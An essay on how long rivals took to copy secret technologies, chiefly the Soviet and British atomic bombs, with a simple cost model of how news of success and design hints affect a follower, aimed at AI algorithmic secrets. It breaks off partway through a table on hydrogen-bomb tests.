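# How long rivals took to copy secret strategic technologies, and what that implies for AI secrets

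## How a replication lag is timed and what news of success can change

When a state or firm builds an important technology in secret, a rival that wants it has to build its own. The replication lag is the time from the first working version, made by the leader, to the first comparable version made by a follower trying to match it. Historians have traced these lags for weapons, aircraft and ciphers, and military planners use them to guess how long an expensive advantage will last. AI developers now face the same question about their algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished techniques for training or running AI models that make the models better or cheaper.

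Replication lags vary widely. The Soviet Union matched the American atomic bomb in about four years, but for decades no rival matched American stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar. In both cases rivals knew that the technology worked, so that knowledge alone can't explain the difference.

### Three clocks

Comparing replication lags requires deciding when to start counting, and there are three reasonable choices. The *success clock* starts with the leader's first working version and gives the replication lag in its ordinary sense. The *news clock* starts when the follower learns that the leader has succeeded. The *commitment clock* starts when the follower puts its full resources into catching up.

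Suppose a leader succeeds in 1950. The follower hears of it in 1953, hesitates until 1957, then spends heavily and has its own version in 1960. The lag is ten years on the success clock, seven on the news clock and three on the commitment clock. All three figures are correct, so someone arguing about how fast secrets leak could pick whichever suited their case. A government that wants to know how long it was the only one with a weapon should use the success clock. The difference between the success clock and the news clock is the time the leader gained by hiding the fact that it had succeeded. The commitment clock comes closest to measuring how hard the thing is to make, since it leaves out the years when the follower had other priorities.

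The problem also arises in real cases. In *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, the US Air Force officer Mark Brow (2017) tried to establish how long the American advantage in stealth lasted. His account offers several starting dates: 1984, when American officials were already confident of a lead; November 1988, when the US made its stealth fighter public; 1989, when the aircraft first flew in combat, over Panama; and 1991, when it faced real air defences in Iraq. He also weighs two end dates, the Serbian shoot-down of an F-117 in March 1999 and the spread of Chinese and Russian defences by about 2002, and prefers the later one. Depending on the dates chosen, the advantage lasted between eight and eighteen years. Neither end date marks a replication, since both concern defences against stealth aircraft, and a rival can end an advantage by finding a counter long before anyone has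 a copy.

The news clock is the hardest of the three to set, because rivals learn of a success gradually. Brow credits Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American bomb project who spied for the Soviet Union, with giving Moscow at least two years' notice that a plutonium weapon was possible. But nobody could know that such a weapon worked until the first test in July 1945. Before then, a spy could report that many capable people were committed to building one, which is weaker evidence. A rival can also see a success without recognizing it. The masts of Chain Home, Britain's early-warning radar network, stood in plain view along the coast, but by Brow's account the Luftwaffe's intelligence chief never mentioned the system as a threat in the run-up to the Battle of Britain.

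### What a follower may lack

A follower that has made up its mind may still lack any of four things.

**Existence knowledge** is knowing that somebody has done a thing, without knowing how. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth distinguished this knowledge from what scientists already knew about the atomic bomb. Smyth had written the official American account of the bomb project, which the government released days after Hiroshima. By 1940, he recalled, scientists everywhere knew that neutrons split uranium, that the splitting frees more neutrons, and that a chain reaction might therefore explode. They knew that uranium-235 splits more readily than the common isotope, and they expected plutonium to behave similarly. They also understood the principles of every separation method that the project later used. They did not know whether a bomb of practical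 military value was possible, until the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 showed everybody that it was.

**Design information** is written or drawn knowledge of how to make the thing, whether it comes from a publication, a theft or a captured specimen. Smyth gave two examples that his report had withheld. One was the nature of the diffusion barriers that separated uranium isotopes at Oak Ridge. The other was xenon's unexpectedly strong absorption of neutrons, which nearly kept the Hanford plutonium plant from running. A rival who knew about the xenon in advance could design around it.

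**Tacit knowledge** is skill gained through practice that documents do not convey. For example, a technician may hear that a pump is about to fail but be unable to describe the sound in writing.

**Industrial capacity** covers the materials, plants, machines and trained workforce that a follower needs once it has the design. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts the workforce for the first bomb at about 130,000 at its peak and compares the project in size with the American car industry.

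These kinds of knowledge rarely arrive separately. A captured engine supplies both existence knowledge and design information, and an engineer who changes employers brings remembered designs as well as practical skill. It is therefore hard to tell what the news alone contributed. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) distinguishes "data hazards", such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon, from "idea hazards", where a general idea does harm even without a detailed specification. Bostrom argues that merely demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible can make it more likely that someone else succeeds in building one, and that a general idea may be all the guidance "a suitably prepared developer" needs. The preparation matters most here, because a developer who needs only the idea already has the skill and the plant, or can get them.

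### The demonstration point

Michael Horowitz's book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) follows major military innovations as they spread from state to state. It dates the spread from the "demonstration point", when existence knowledge becomes widespread. The Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* quotes his definition of this point as the first time that "the potential of its full capabilities is reasonably known in the international system" through something a first mover does. For nuclear weapons, that was Hiroshima. Moritz Weiss's *How to Become a First Mover* similarly distinguishes first movers, who develop a new technology, from second movers, who adopt one that somebody has already demonstrated.

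In Horowitz's theory, news of the innovation at the demonstration point prompts rivals to respond. They can try to adopt the innovation or counter it. They can also use diplomacy, by joining others against the first mover, siding with the first mover or staying neutral. The innovation spreads more slowly, and fewer states try to adopt it, when it requires more money or more organisational change, meaning changes to an armed force's doctrine, training and habits. Horowitz rates aircraft carriers high on both, nuclear weapons high on money but low on organisational change, and suicide terrorism low on money but high on organisational change.

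The moment of demonstration isn't always easy to find. The Yale reviewer objects that aircraft carriers changed so much over the decades that no single event demonstrated them. The reviewer also objects that Horowitz seems to count only a full American-style carrier group as success, so that France, with a smaller but serviceable carrier, has failed to adopt. Anyone who measures a replication lag has the same difficulty deciding what counts as "comparable". If only a supercarrier counts, France's lag has not ended, but if a working carrier that launches jets by catapult is enough, it ended long ago.

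Leaders have understood the value of delaying the moment when a rival learns that a problem has been solved. Brow quotes Alan Brown, a Lockheed engineer who worked on stealth, as saying that secrecy not only protects information but also serves "to deny an adversary the knowledge that a problem has been solved".

### Wiener's fifty per cent

The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the most quotable estimate of how much it helps to know that a problem has an answer. In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of his book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (first published in 1950), he wrote that once a scientist attacks a problem he knows to have an answer, his whole attitude changes, and he "is already some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer".

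Wiener reasoned by analogy with codebreaking. The most useful thing a codebreaker can know about a message is that it means something, which is why people mix meaningless messages in with real ones to frustrate codebreakers. Wiener thought of nature as a code that scientists try to read, and he concluded that the only secret about the atomic bomb the United States might have kept was that a bomb was possible. Once that was known, he expected others to build one in "merely a few years anywhere in the world".

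The fifty per cent is a figure of speech. Wiener offered no measurement for it and didn't specify whether he meant half the time, money or mental effort. The nearest thing to data in the chapter is a wartime anecdote. An integral equation of a kind he had helped to solve turned up in three separate military projects, but secrecy kept the solution from passing between them, so the work was, in effect, done three times. He put the loss at six months to a year, and probably a good deal more. But the other teams lacked both the solution and the knowledge that one existed, so the anecdote doesn't show how much that knowledge alone would have helped.

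He also scorned "know-how", the American belief in a special national technique that would keep the country ahead. He argued that the bomb project had depended on Bohr, Fermi, Szilard and other foreigners, whom the Nazi threat had brought together. This is a good argument against national pride, but it does little to show that tacit knowledge was unimportant. If the skill came to America in the heads of particular people, a follower without those people would have trouble reproducing the work.

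Smyth, who knew the plants, made a narrower prediction. He wrote that, given the disclosure and the basic physics, any great industrial country with competent scientists and engineers could "eventually" make atomic bombs. He doubted that published reports or spying mattered much compared with knowledge of the principles and "the certainty that success could be achieved", and he added that the follower faced an enormous industrial effort in any case. His view of the value of the news is close to Wiener's, but his prediction falls far short of "anywhere in the world". Smyth was not a neutral judge, since his own report could easily be accused of having helped the Soviet Union, and he conceded that nobody could really estimate how much published reports or spying had contributed. Brow holds that Soviet spies shortened the work considerably.

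### A worked search

A small example shows what "half way" could mean. Suppose there are four possible routes to a technology, and at most one of them works. Each route takes one year to try and costs *c*. Before any news arrives, the follower believes there is a 40% chance that one of the four works, or 10% for each. It tries them in turn and stops when it succeeds.

With 60% probability nothing works, and the follower pays for all four routes. With 40% probability something does. The good route is then equally likely to come first, second, third or last, so the follower pays for 2.5 routes on average. The expected bill is

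0.6 × 4*c* + 0.4 × 2.5*c* = 3.4*c*.

The follower succeeds only four times in ten. If success is worth *V*, the search is worth starting only when 0.4*V* is more than 3.4*c*, so *V* must exceed 8.5*c*.

Suppose the follower then learns that somebody has succeeded, and takes this as proof that one of its own four routes works. There is no longer a 60% chance of paying for four failures. The expected cost falls to 2.5*c*, and the search is worth starting whenever success is worth more than that. The news can make a project that looked foolish look sensible, even though neither the physics nor the budget has changed.

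If a working route exists, the follower takes 2.5 years on average to find it, with or without news of the rival's success, because the follower still has to find out which route works.

For that, the follower needs a hint, meaning some scrap of design information. A follower that learns two particular routes are dead ends has only two left to try, and if one of them works, the search takes 1.5 years on average. A follower can also get a hint without news of success, for instance from an old laboratory report of failures that doesn't show whether anyone later succeeded. The table shows all four combinations of news and hint, and the last column adds three years to build the plant.

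| What the follower has | Average search cost | Success must be worth more than | Average search, if a route works | Search plus three-year construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.4*c* | 8.5*c* | 2.5 years | 5.5 years |
| Hint only | about 1.9*c* | 7.5*c* | 1.5 years | 4.5 years |
| News only | 2.5*c* | 2.5*c* | 2.5 years | 5.5 years |
| News and hint | 1.5*c* | 1.5*c* | 1.5 years | 4.5 years |

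The hint alone hardly changes the decision to start, because ruling out two routes also lowers the odds that any route works, from 40% to 25%. The news alone changes that decision greatly, lowering the value threshold by about 70%, but it doesn't shorten the schedule at all. Construction takes three years in every row. Wiener's half is therefore too low for the fall in the threshold and too high for the time saved. The thresholds leave out the cost of the plant, which matters a good deal, as discussed below.

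The one way news of success could still save time is by keeping the follower from giving up, which is probably close to what he meant by a change of attitude. Without the news, each failure is discouraging, because the chance that any of the four routes works drops from 40% to 33%, then to 25%, then to 14%. The follower should still carry on, since each remaining route has become more likely to be the right one. But ministers and research directors do not always reason this way, and a project that has failed three years running is easy to cancel. If they know that one of the routes works, three failures prove that it is the fourth.

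### Doubt, bad news and early factories

The result in this example depends heavily on the assumed 40%. If the follower starts with probability *p* that some route works, success must be worth more than (4/*p* − 1.5)*c*. That threshold is 38.5*c* at 10% and about 2.9*c* at 90%, close to the 2.5*c* that applies under certainty. News of success therefore matters most to people who had serious doubts. A physicist who was already nearly sure gains little from it, but it may greatly change the view of a minister who controls the funding and had dismissed the physicist's claims.

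Real news doesn't always raise the odds to 100%, because the leader's success doesn't prove that the follower can succeed with its own people and machine tools. If the news raises the odds only to 80%, the threshold falls to 3.5*c*.

Even false news of success can start a programme. In March 1951 Argentina's president, Juan Perón, announced what Time's *Perón's Atom* reported as the "controlled liberation of atomic energy" by a thermonuclear process. The claim rested on the work of Ronald Richter, who had measured his "success" with a Geiger counter. Scientists abroad soon dismissed it, according to ITER's *Proyecto Huemul*, and Richter later went to jail for misleading Perón. But the announcement prompted the American astrophysicist Lyman Spitzer to think about controlled fusion. Energy Encyclopedia's *Early Fusion Research* traces his stellarator, a magnetic device for confining hot gas,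 and Princeton's Project Matterhorn in part to the Argentine announcement. An announcement that hardly any expert believed can't have raised the odds by much. It seems to have worked by drawing attention to the problem, an effect the arithmetic above leaves out. Fusion research had other triggers too. In 1950 a letter from a young Soviet soldier, Oleg Lavrentiev, had led Andrei Sakharov and Igor Tamm to start working on fusion.

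Suppose the follower also needs a plant that costs 20*c*. If it can wait until it has found the working route before it pays for construction, the news only lowers the threshold from 28.5*c* to 22.5*c*. The news is worth most when the follower has to pay for the plant before it knows whether any route works, as the United States did when it built Oak Ridge and Hanford ahead of the first test. Success must then be worth more than 58.5*c* without the news, but still only 22.5*c* with it. The news can also save time indirectly. If the same plant serves whichever route turns out to work, a confident follower can start the three years of construction while it searches and finish in 3.25 years on average instead of 5.5.

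### Trying every route at once

The follower can instead try all four routes at once, which costs 4*c* whatever the result and gives an answer in one year. The news lowers the value that success must exceed to justify this from 10*c* to 4*c*. A follower that values success at 6*c* would therefore have done nothing before the announcement, but afterwards it can justify a crash programme. With three years of construction, it finishes in four years.

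Here the news and the hint partly swap roles. Ruling out two routes cuts the cost from 4*c* to 2*c*, but the search still takes a year, so the hint now saves money instead of time. The news can bring the result forward by making the crash programme affordable, but only for a follower that would otherwise have stayed out or gone slowly for lack of confidence. For a follower that would have searched anyway, running the routes together costs an extra 1.5*c* and saves 1.5 years on average. Both the extra cost and the time saved arise only if a route works, so the news doesn't change the trade-off.

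To search in parallel, the follower also needs enough people for four teams. Wiener thought the United States led the world in putting many scientists and large sums of money into a single project. A country with one good team of physicists has to try the routes one at a time, however sure it is of the answer.

If this picture is roughly right, the historical record should show that news of success led rivals to start or enlarge programmes and that hints shortened their searches, but that they still had to build the factories. A case in which news alone, without leaked designs or new spending, cut years off the work would be evidence against this picture.

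### Which past cases count

Forecasting a new lag from old ones requires a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to be informative. The choice of class can determine the forecast. Atomic bombs and stealth aircraft are both secret American military technologies, but a class that contains both gives forecasts ranging from a few years to several decades. Grouping cases by what the follower lacked makes more sense. Lags spent mostly on building plants are a poor guide to an algorithmic secret that a rival could try out on computers it already owns, though they may be a good guide if the rival doesn't have the computers.

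The list of completed lags is also a biased sample. South Korea has no lag because, as the Yale reviewer notes, it abandoned its nuclear weapons programme once the United States extended its nuclear protection. That doesn't show that its engineers couldn't have built the bomb. North Korea, with one of the poorest economies in the world, wanted the bomb enough to get it. An average of completed lags also leaves out followers that are still trying, whose lags are unknown, and so makes copying look quicker than it is. Secrets whose existence never leaked are missing too, because no rival knew there was anything to copy.

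## The Soviet and British atomic bombs

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union followed on 29 August 1949 and Britain in October 1952. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Toby Ord, 2022) dates the French bomb to 1960 and the Chinese one to 1964. All four countries learned of Hiroshima at the same time, but the Soviet Union took four years to follow and China took nineteen.

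The Soviet Union had good physicists, thousands of pages of stolen documents and a ruler who would spare no expense, but it had very little uranium. Britain had scientists who had helped to build the American bomb. Comparing the two countries gives a rough idea of how much these advantages helped.

### What a bomb required

Ord sets out the work as a tree of prerequisites. Every country needed the basic science, a major political commitment and a development programme. It could make its bomb from either enriched uranium or plutonium, and there was more than one way to get each material. Ord grades the difficulty of each step by how the five powers that tried to build a bomb during the war had fared. Almost any major power could manage an easy step within a year, while an extreme step took many years of worldwide research or the largest industrial project ever undertaken.

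The American bomb project spent 60% of its money on Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, 20% on the Hanford plutonium plant, and 4% on Los Alamos, which designed the bombs. About two thirds of the total went on building plants and a third on running them. Ord warns that such spending figures understate the importance of insight, because first-rate physicists cost little to employ but were very hard to find.

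### Early warnings

Soviet physicists had their own early research to build on. Between 1939 and 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton worked out the conditions for an explosive chain reaction. They drew on the same published paper that led two refugee physicists in Birmingham to conclude that a bomb was feasible. The historian David Holloway, who wrote the standard account, *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), recounts this in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). The German invasion in June 1941 stopped nearly all the Soviet work.

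A month later a committee of British physicists finished the MAUD report, which concluded that Britain could build a uranium bomb within a few years. Churchill decided to go ahead. In Washington the head of the American uranium committee filed the report away without showing it to his scientists, until Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had answered. Moscow received a copy or summary through the spy John Cairncross in the autumn of 1941 but did nothing with it. The German army was driving towards the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the security services, suspected a trap. *Stalin & the Bomb* (Carnegie Quarterly, 1995) quotes a KGB officer as saying that Beria thought the enemy wanted to lure the Soviet Union into huge spending on work "which had no future". His doubt that a bomb could be built gave him good reason to distrust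 a document that explained how to build one.

Soviet interest revived partly because the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics, and concluded that the Americans had a secret project. He wrote to Stalin about it in April 1942, according to the New York Review of Books. On 28 September that year, after further intelligence about German work, Stalin ordered a study of whether a uranium bomb was possible.

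The project that followed was tiny. Its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, doubted that it could produce anything in time for the war. Ord counts about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria were still asking for only 400 more people.

### Hiroshima

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that made the bomb the country's highest priority. The decree set up a special committee to direct the work and a new body to manage the plants. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and not to spare expense. By 1951, according to official figures that Holloway cites, the programme employed more than 600,000 people, over four times the Manhattan Project's peak workforce, even though the country had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war.

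This seems to show clearly how knowing that a weapon is possible can help a rival build it, and Ord reads it roughly that way. He counts the fact that a bomb was feasible among the project's most important secrets, and compares a government that doesn't know this to a bidder in an auction where the losers also pay.

But Hiroshima also showed Stalin that a rival had the weapon and was willing to use it. In the four-route search described earlier, news raised only the odds of success. In August 1945 the value of success rose at the same time, so the Soviet case can't separate the two effects. Some of the pressure came before the bombing. Truman hinted at a powerful new weapon during the Potsdam conference in July, and three Soviet participants later recalled Stalin saying, in one form or another, that the Americans might use it to shape the postwar settlement and that the Soviet project must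 go faster. He already knew from his spies that a test was due, but the bomb's destructiveness and the Americans' decision to drop it on a city seem to have surprised him.

### Four years by every clock

The three measures of the lag nearly agree for the Soviet bomb, which is rare. The lag was four years and six weeks from the first American test, four years and three weeks from Hiroshima, and four years and nine days from Stalin's decree. The measures are close because the United States revealed its success within three weeks of the test and Stalin issued his decree within two weeks of that.

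Dating the commitment from the September 1942 study gives a longer figure, almost seven years. It seems wrong to count fifty people as a full commitment, but starting in August 1945 leaves out real preparation. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* quotes a report by RAND, an American defence research institute, according to which the Russians were probably not "too far behind" in knowledge and skill by 1945.

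The United States took less than three years to go from full commitment, which Ord dates to September 1942, to its first test. The Soviet Union took four, even though it knew that a bomb was possible and had a description of one. The interval from first reactor to first bomb was almost the same in both countries, at 31 months in the United States (from December 1942) and 32 in the Soviet Union (from December 1946). Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, notes that no country since has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did. But the Soviet economy was in ruins, so without the news and the spying its bomb might have taken much longer.

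### What the spies sent

Spies in the American and British programmes passed on about 10,000 pages, by one Soviet estimate. Fuchs, who was born in Germany and went to Los Alamos with the British team, supplied data on plutonium, which Soviet scientists had no sample of, and later a detailed account of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who volunteered to spy at nineteen, gave a second account of the bomb and information on enriching uranium. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that draws on Soviet intelligence files, reports that another spy supplied plant designs from Oak Ridge and a different one supplied data on a Canadian reactor. This list may be incomplete. Two historians had just identified another spy, Oscar Seborer, when The Moscow Times published *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019), and they were still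 waiting for files that would show what he knew.

Kurchatov couldn't tell his staff where this material came from, so he offered it as suggestions in meetings. His colleagues credited him with remarkable intuition, then repeated the research themselves.

Intelligence helped most where Soviet physicists had made a mistake. They had calculated that a reactor would not run on natural uranium, and since they had no way to enrich uranium, reactors seemed out of reach. In 1943 spies reported that the British and Americans were working on natural-uranium reactors. By Ord's account, the Soviet physicists returned to the problem and almost immediately found an arrangement that would work. They needed only to know that a route they had ruled out was open. This possibility did not arise in the four-route search, where a follower always recognises a working route on trying it. Specific news can spare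 a follower the years it might lose by wrongly ruling one out. German scientists made a comparable mistake when they measured graphite wrongly and rejected it for their reactors. The British made the same error but had American allies to correct them, while the Germans never found out.

The first Soviet bomb followed the American plutonium design. Khariton, who led the design work, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov were under pressure to be quick. Two separate spies had described the same weapon, which made a deception unlikely, and the scientists believed they could lose their lives if the test failed. They would have started with a uranium bomb if they could have enriched uranium in time, but they had no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

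The second Soviet test, on 24 September 1951, used the Soviet laboratory's own design. Gordin's article gives its yield as 38 kilotons, against about 21 for the American bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Soviet designers therefore surpassed the stolen design two years after copying it, which suggests that having it did not save them much more than two years. That figure could be too low, because they had learned from building the copy, or too high, because they might have finished their own design sooner if the copy had not come first.

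### Estimates of the time saved

Several people have put a figure on how much the spies helped. Flerov gave his estimate to a British writer in 1989, according to an account in Salon. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes Holloway's estimate from *Stalin and the Bomb* and describes the doubts that Gordin raised in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009). Ord reports the reasoning of Richard Rhodes, who wrote two histories of nuclear weapons.

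| Who | Time saved | How they reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Gordin | Perhaps none | Soviet scientists had to check and adapt everything the spies sent |
| Flerov | One or two years at most; later, 18 months to two years | Personal recollection |
| Rhodes | Two years | Moscow learned of the plutonium route in March 1943 instead of August 1945 |
| Holloway | About two to three years | Judgement that Soviet science and industry could have produced a bomb by 1951 or 1952 unaided |

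Other sources tend to estimate that spying saved the Soviets about two years, but their agreement adds little evidence because it comes largely from writers reading one another. Burr (2009), introducing declassified documents on the 1949 test, says the spying saved "a year or two" and cites Holloway's book. The Federation of American Scientists gives about two years "according to some estimates".

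Flerov had worked on the bomb, but he said he never saw any spy material, so his estimate was also a guess. He also had a motive to play down the spying, because he thought the intelligence service was claiming far too much of the credit. His interviewer pointed out that even two years is a long time when the Americans needed only three to build their bomb.

Khariton was better placed to judge, since he had used some of the stolen documents. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov (1993) reject the claim that Soviet intelligence, rather than Soviet physicists, produced the first bomb. According to a summary in *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993), their case rests partly on work done before 1941. They were taking sides in what Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, calls a "bitter dispute" between scientists and intelligence services over who deserved the credit. But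 Kurchatov wrote to a senior official at the time that the spies' material had let his team bypass "many very labor-intensive phases" of the work, which counts against playing down the spies' role too far.

Rhodes's argument is the most explicit, but it is incomplete, because learning about plutonium 29 months early saves 29 months only if the follower can act on the information. In 1943 Kurchatov had about fifty people and a couple of tonnes of uranium. He could do calculations and laboratory work and begin to think about pure graphite, but he couldn't build a plutonium plant.

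Holloway's range is the highest of the four. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* calls it a subjective guess, but defers to it slightly because nobody writing in English has studied the programme more thoroughly than Holloway. The essay also argues, against Gordin, that espionage probably saved some time because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. That seems right, and Gordin himself concedes that the spies "surely saved much uncertainty", which mattered a good deal to scientists working under Beria.

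### Why uranium set the pace

A bomb test requires both a finished design and enough material. According to the encyclopedia article *Soviet atomic bomb project*, the first production reactor was running in mid-1948 and the first plutonium metal was produced in mid-1949. The test followed within weeks or a few months, so the design must have been nearly ready when the metal arrived.

The wait for plutonium limited how much time the stolen design could have saved. If Soviet designers working alone would have finished by mid-1949, the design saved no time, because they would still have been waiting for plutonium. If they would have needed until mid-1951, it saved two years. Any further saving must have come from information that helped produce the plutonium sooner, such as the 1943 news about reactors.

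Getting the uranium was the hardest part. In August 1945 the Soviet leadership didn't know where it would come from. The country had barely prospected for it, and the Combined Development Trust, an Anglo-American body, had bought up nearly all the known supply, mostly from the Belgian Congo. American troops had also removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that the Soviets were about to occupy. Soviet prospectors didn't find the large deposits in the mountains of their German occupation zone until 1946. About half of the 600,000 people in the programme in 1951 were looking for uranium or mining it.

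In 1945 Khariton and a colleague found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in the German town of Neustadt. Kurchatov estimated that it saved a year in building the first Soviet reactor. Flerov's lower estimate of the time saved by all the spying was also a year, though saving a year on an experimental reactor did not necessarily bring the bomb a year closer.

The Soviets also had to build and run the plants. Nikolaus Riehl, who had produced uranium metal for the German project, became a central figure at the Soviet plant that made it, and brought practical experience that spies could not have supplied. Even so, Holloway says, faults shut the first plutonium reactor for a year. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947, and Beria had to write to Stalin to say that they would miss the date. The project ran two years late, though its speed astonished and alarmed Washington.

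The Soviet Union spent most of its four years on mines, reactors and chemical works that nobody could steal, so it is misleading to say that it stole the bomb. But spies influenced which plants it built, and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that this undermined the uranium embargo. The poor ore available to the Soviet Union was good enough for making plutonium, whereas enriching uranium from it would have been slower and more expensive.

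### The dispute over the Smyth Report

The United States deliberately published some of its information about the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, commissioned the Smyth Report because thousands of scientists were about to go home and would talk. An official account would mark what they could discuss, and the government could prosecute anyone who went further. Groves held back the most technical matters. His critics in Washington objected that he was guarding the wrong things, because the general outline would save a rival more time than the technical details. In *Red Cloud at Dawn*, Gordin finds the critics "more right than wrong".

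The outline was a hint in the sense used earlier. It showed which methods of separating isotopes had worked, and its omissions indicated which probably had not. It also gave the total cost, so a government could plan for the expense.

Ord disagrees about the report's value to the Soviet Union. He thinks it would have helped other countries greatly but gave the Soviets little that their spies had not, and mainly confirmed what the spies had sent. He makes one exception, for a sentence in the first printing about the xenon problem at Hanford, which Smyth later listed among the things withheld. The Americans removed the sentence from the next version, and Soviet readers who compared the two line by line noticed that it was missing.

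Ord and Gordin may both be right about the Smyth Report, because they have different readers in mind. Kurchatov, who saw the stolen documents, didn't need it. The thousands of engineers who joined after August 1945 couldn't see those documents, but they could read the published report, which Gordin describes as their checklist and primer in nuclear engineering.

The Smyth Report also complicates every estimate of how much time the spies saved. Without spies, the Soviet Union would still have had the report and would have relied on it more heavily. Neither Groves nor his critics knew in 1945 how much information the Soviet Union already had.

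### What American forecasters expected

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, more likely the later date |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly not before 1970 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
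| *Outcome* | | *August 1949* |

Gordin, who collected most of these forecasts, notes that people with more access to secrets tended to make less accurate ones. Groves had the most access, and his were the least accurate. In September 1945 he told the War Department that the Soviet Union would need up to ten years, and within two months his estimates had lengthened. Vince Houghton's *Industrial Hubris* (2014) traces Groves's confidence to the American industrialists he had consulted. One DuPont official told him that Soviet mechanics let machinery "pound itself to death". In 1948 Groves wrote that the Soviet Union could not build a bomb within a decade even if the United States had sent it the complete blueprints.

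Some industrialists made more accurate estimates. Walter Carpenter, the president of DuPont, thought the Soviet Union would need "at least four or five years" to build a plant like Hanford if it already had the basic plans. The Soviet Union had plutonium in just under four years.

Groves was right that the shortage of uranium and the state of Soviet industry held the programme back, but he wrongly assumed an ordinary level of effort. Gordin argues that Stalin could take labour and machinery from an impoverished population, and strip factories from Eastern Europe, in a way that no normal economic forecast would allow for. Groves also knew more than the other forecasters about Soviet spying, yet he seems to have left it out of his estimate.

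The CIA made a different mistake. Its analysts began in 1946 with a range of 1950 to 1953 for the first Soviet bomb, then moved steadily towards the later end (Donald Steury, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, 2005). According to the July 1948 memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (Atomic Archive), the Soviet leadership was "seriously disturbed by the lack of progress" in 1947. This was probably true, but the programme was late relative to Kurchatov's promise of a bomb in 1947, not the American guess of 1953.

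The main cause was a mistaken belief, based on prewar geological surveys, that the Soviet Union had very little uranium. Late in 1946 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was producing very pure calcium, of a grade used to make uranium metal. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, about a hundred times the American rate of calcium production. Analysts calculated that this was enough to make as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but they set the result aside because they believed the Soviet Union didn't have enough ore.

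The analysts made their best calculation early, in June 1947. They assumed that the Soviet Union might by then have a small experimental reactor, added the 31 months that the Americans had needed from that point, and got January 1950, which they treated as the earliest possible date. The reactor had in fact started in December 1946, and adding 31 months to that date gives July 1949, a month before the test. Simply copying the American timetable would have given a better forecast than three years of analysis, though this is a single case and some of the accuracy is luck. Steury thinks American experience was a poor guide because it made no allowance for spying, captured specialists or the certainty that a bomb would work. Those advantages must have roughly offset the shortage of uranium and the damage of the war.

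The CIA repeated its mid-1953 estimate five days before the Soviet test. It did so again on 20 September 1949, three weeks after it.

### Britain

Britain led the world in the theory of the bomb in 1941 and decided to build one before it joined forces with the Americans. Its scientists then worked at Los Alamos, and because Britain was a partner in the Combined Development Trust, the uranium embargo did not restrict it. Yet it did not test its first bomb until October 1952, more than three years after the Soviet Union.

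Britain's lag was a little over seven years, measured from either the first American success or the news of it. The US Congress cut off the exchange of atomic secrets in 1946, and Clement Attlee's government decided in January 1947 to build a British bomb. Measured from that commitment, the lag was five years and nine months, well over a year longer than the Soviet crash programme took. Britain's late decision therefore accounts for only part of the difference between the British and Soviet lags.

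The contrast between the Soviet and British programs is sharper because Fuchs worked for both. After the war he went to Harwell, the British atomic laboratory, and stayed until he was exposed in 1950. Britain therefore had Fuchs himself, including whatever he knew but had never written down, yet the Soviet Union, which had his documents, got its bomb first.

The most likely explanation is that the British knew a great deal about designing and assembling bombs, which was not the bottleneck. Los Alamos did that work, and it accounted for 4% of the American bomb project's budget. Britain still had to build reactors and produce plutonium itself, in peacetime, with an exhausted economy and an ally that already had the bomb. Stalin, who had no such ally, put hundreds of thousands of people to work, many of them prisoners.

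Britain's experience at Los Alamos may still have helped, since the British bomb might have come even later without it. Britain and the Soviet Union differed in too many ways for a comparison to show how much each advantage mattered. But their histories are evidence against the idea that a rival with both the design and the people will soon have the weapon.

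## Five countries and the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb also fuses light ones and can be a hundred or more times as powerful. The most powerful kind needs two stages, an idea that the physicists Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out at Los Alamos early in 1951. Four other countries later arrived at the same idea. All four had already tested an atomic bomb by then, so they had nuclear plants, trained weapon designers and somewhere to test. The hydrogen bomb is therefore a better case than the atomic bomb for judging how much an idea matters, because these countries were not also held back by a shortage of uranium.

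### Which tests to count

| Country | Leaders commit | Designers find the idea | First full-size two-stage test | Commitment to test | Lag behind the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | January 1950 | Early 1951 | 1 November 1952 | 2 years 9 months | – |
| Soviet Union | February 1950 | March–April 1954 | 22 November 1955 | 5 years 9 months | 3 years |
| Britain | 1954 | Disputed | 8 November 1957 | 3 to 4 years | 5 years |
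| China | February 1965 | November 1965 | 17 June 1967 | 2 years 4 months | 14 years 7 months |
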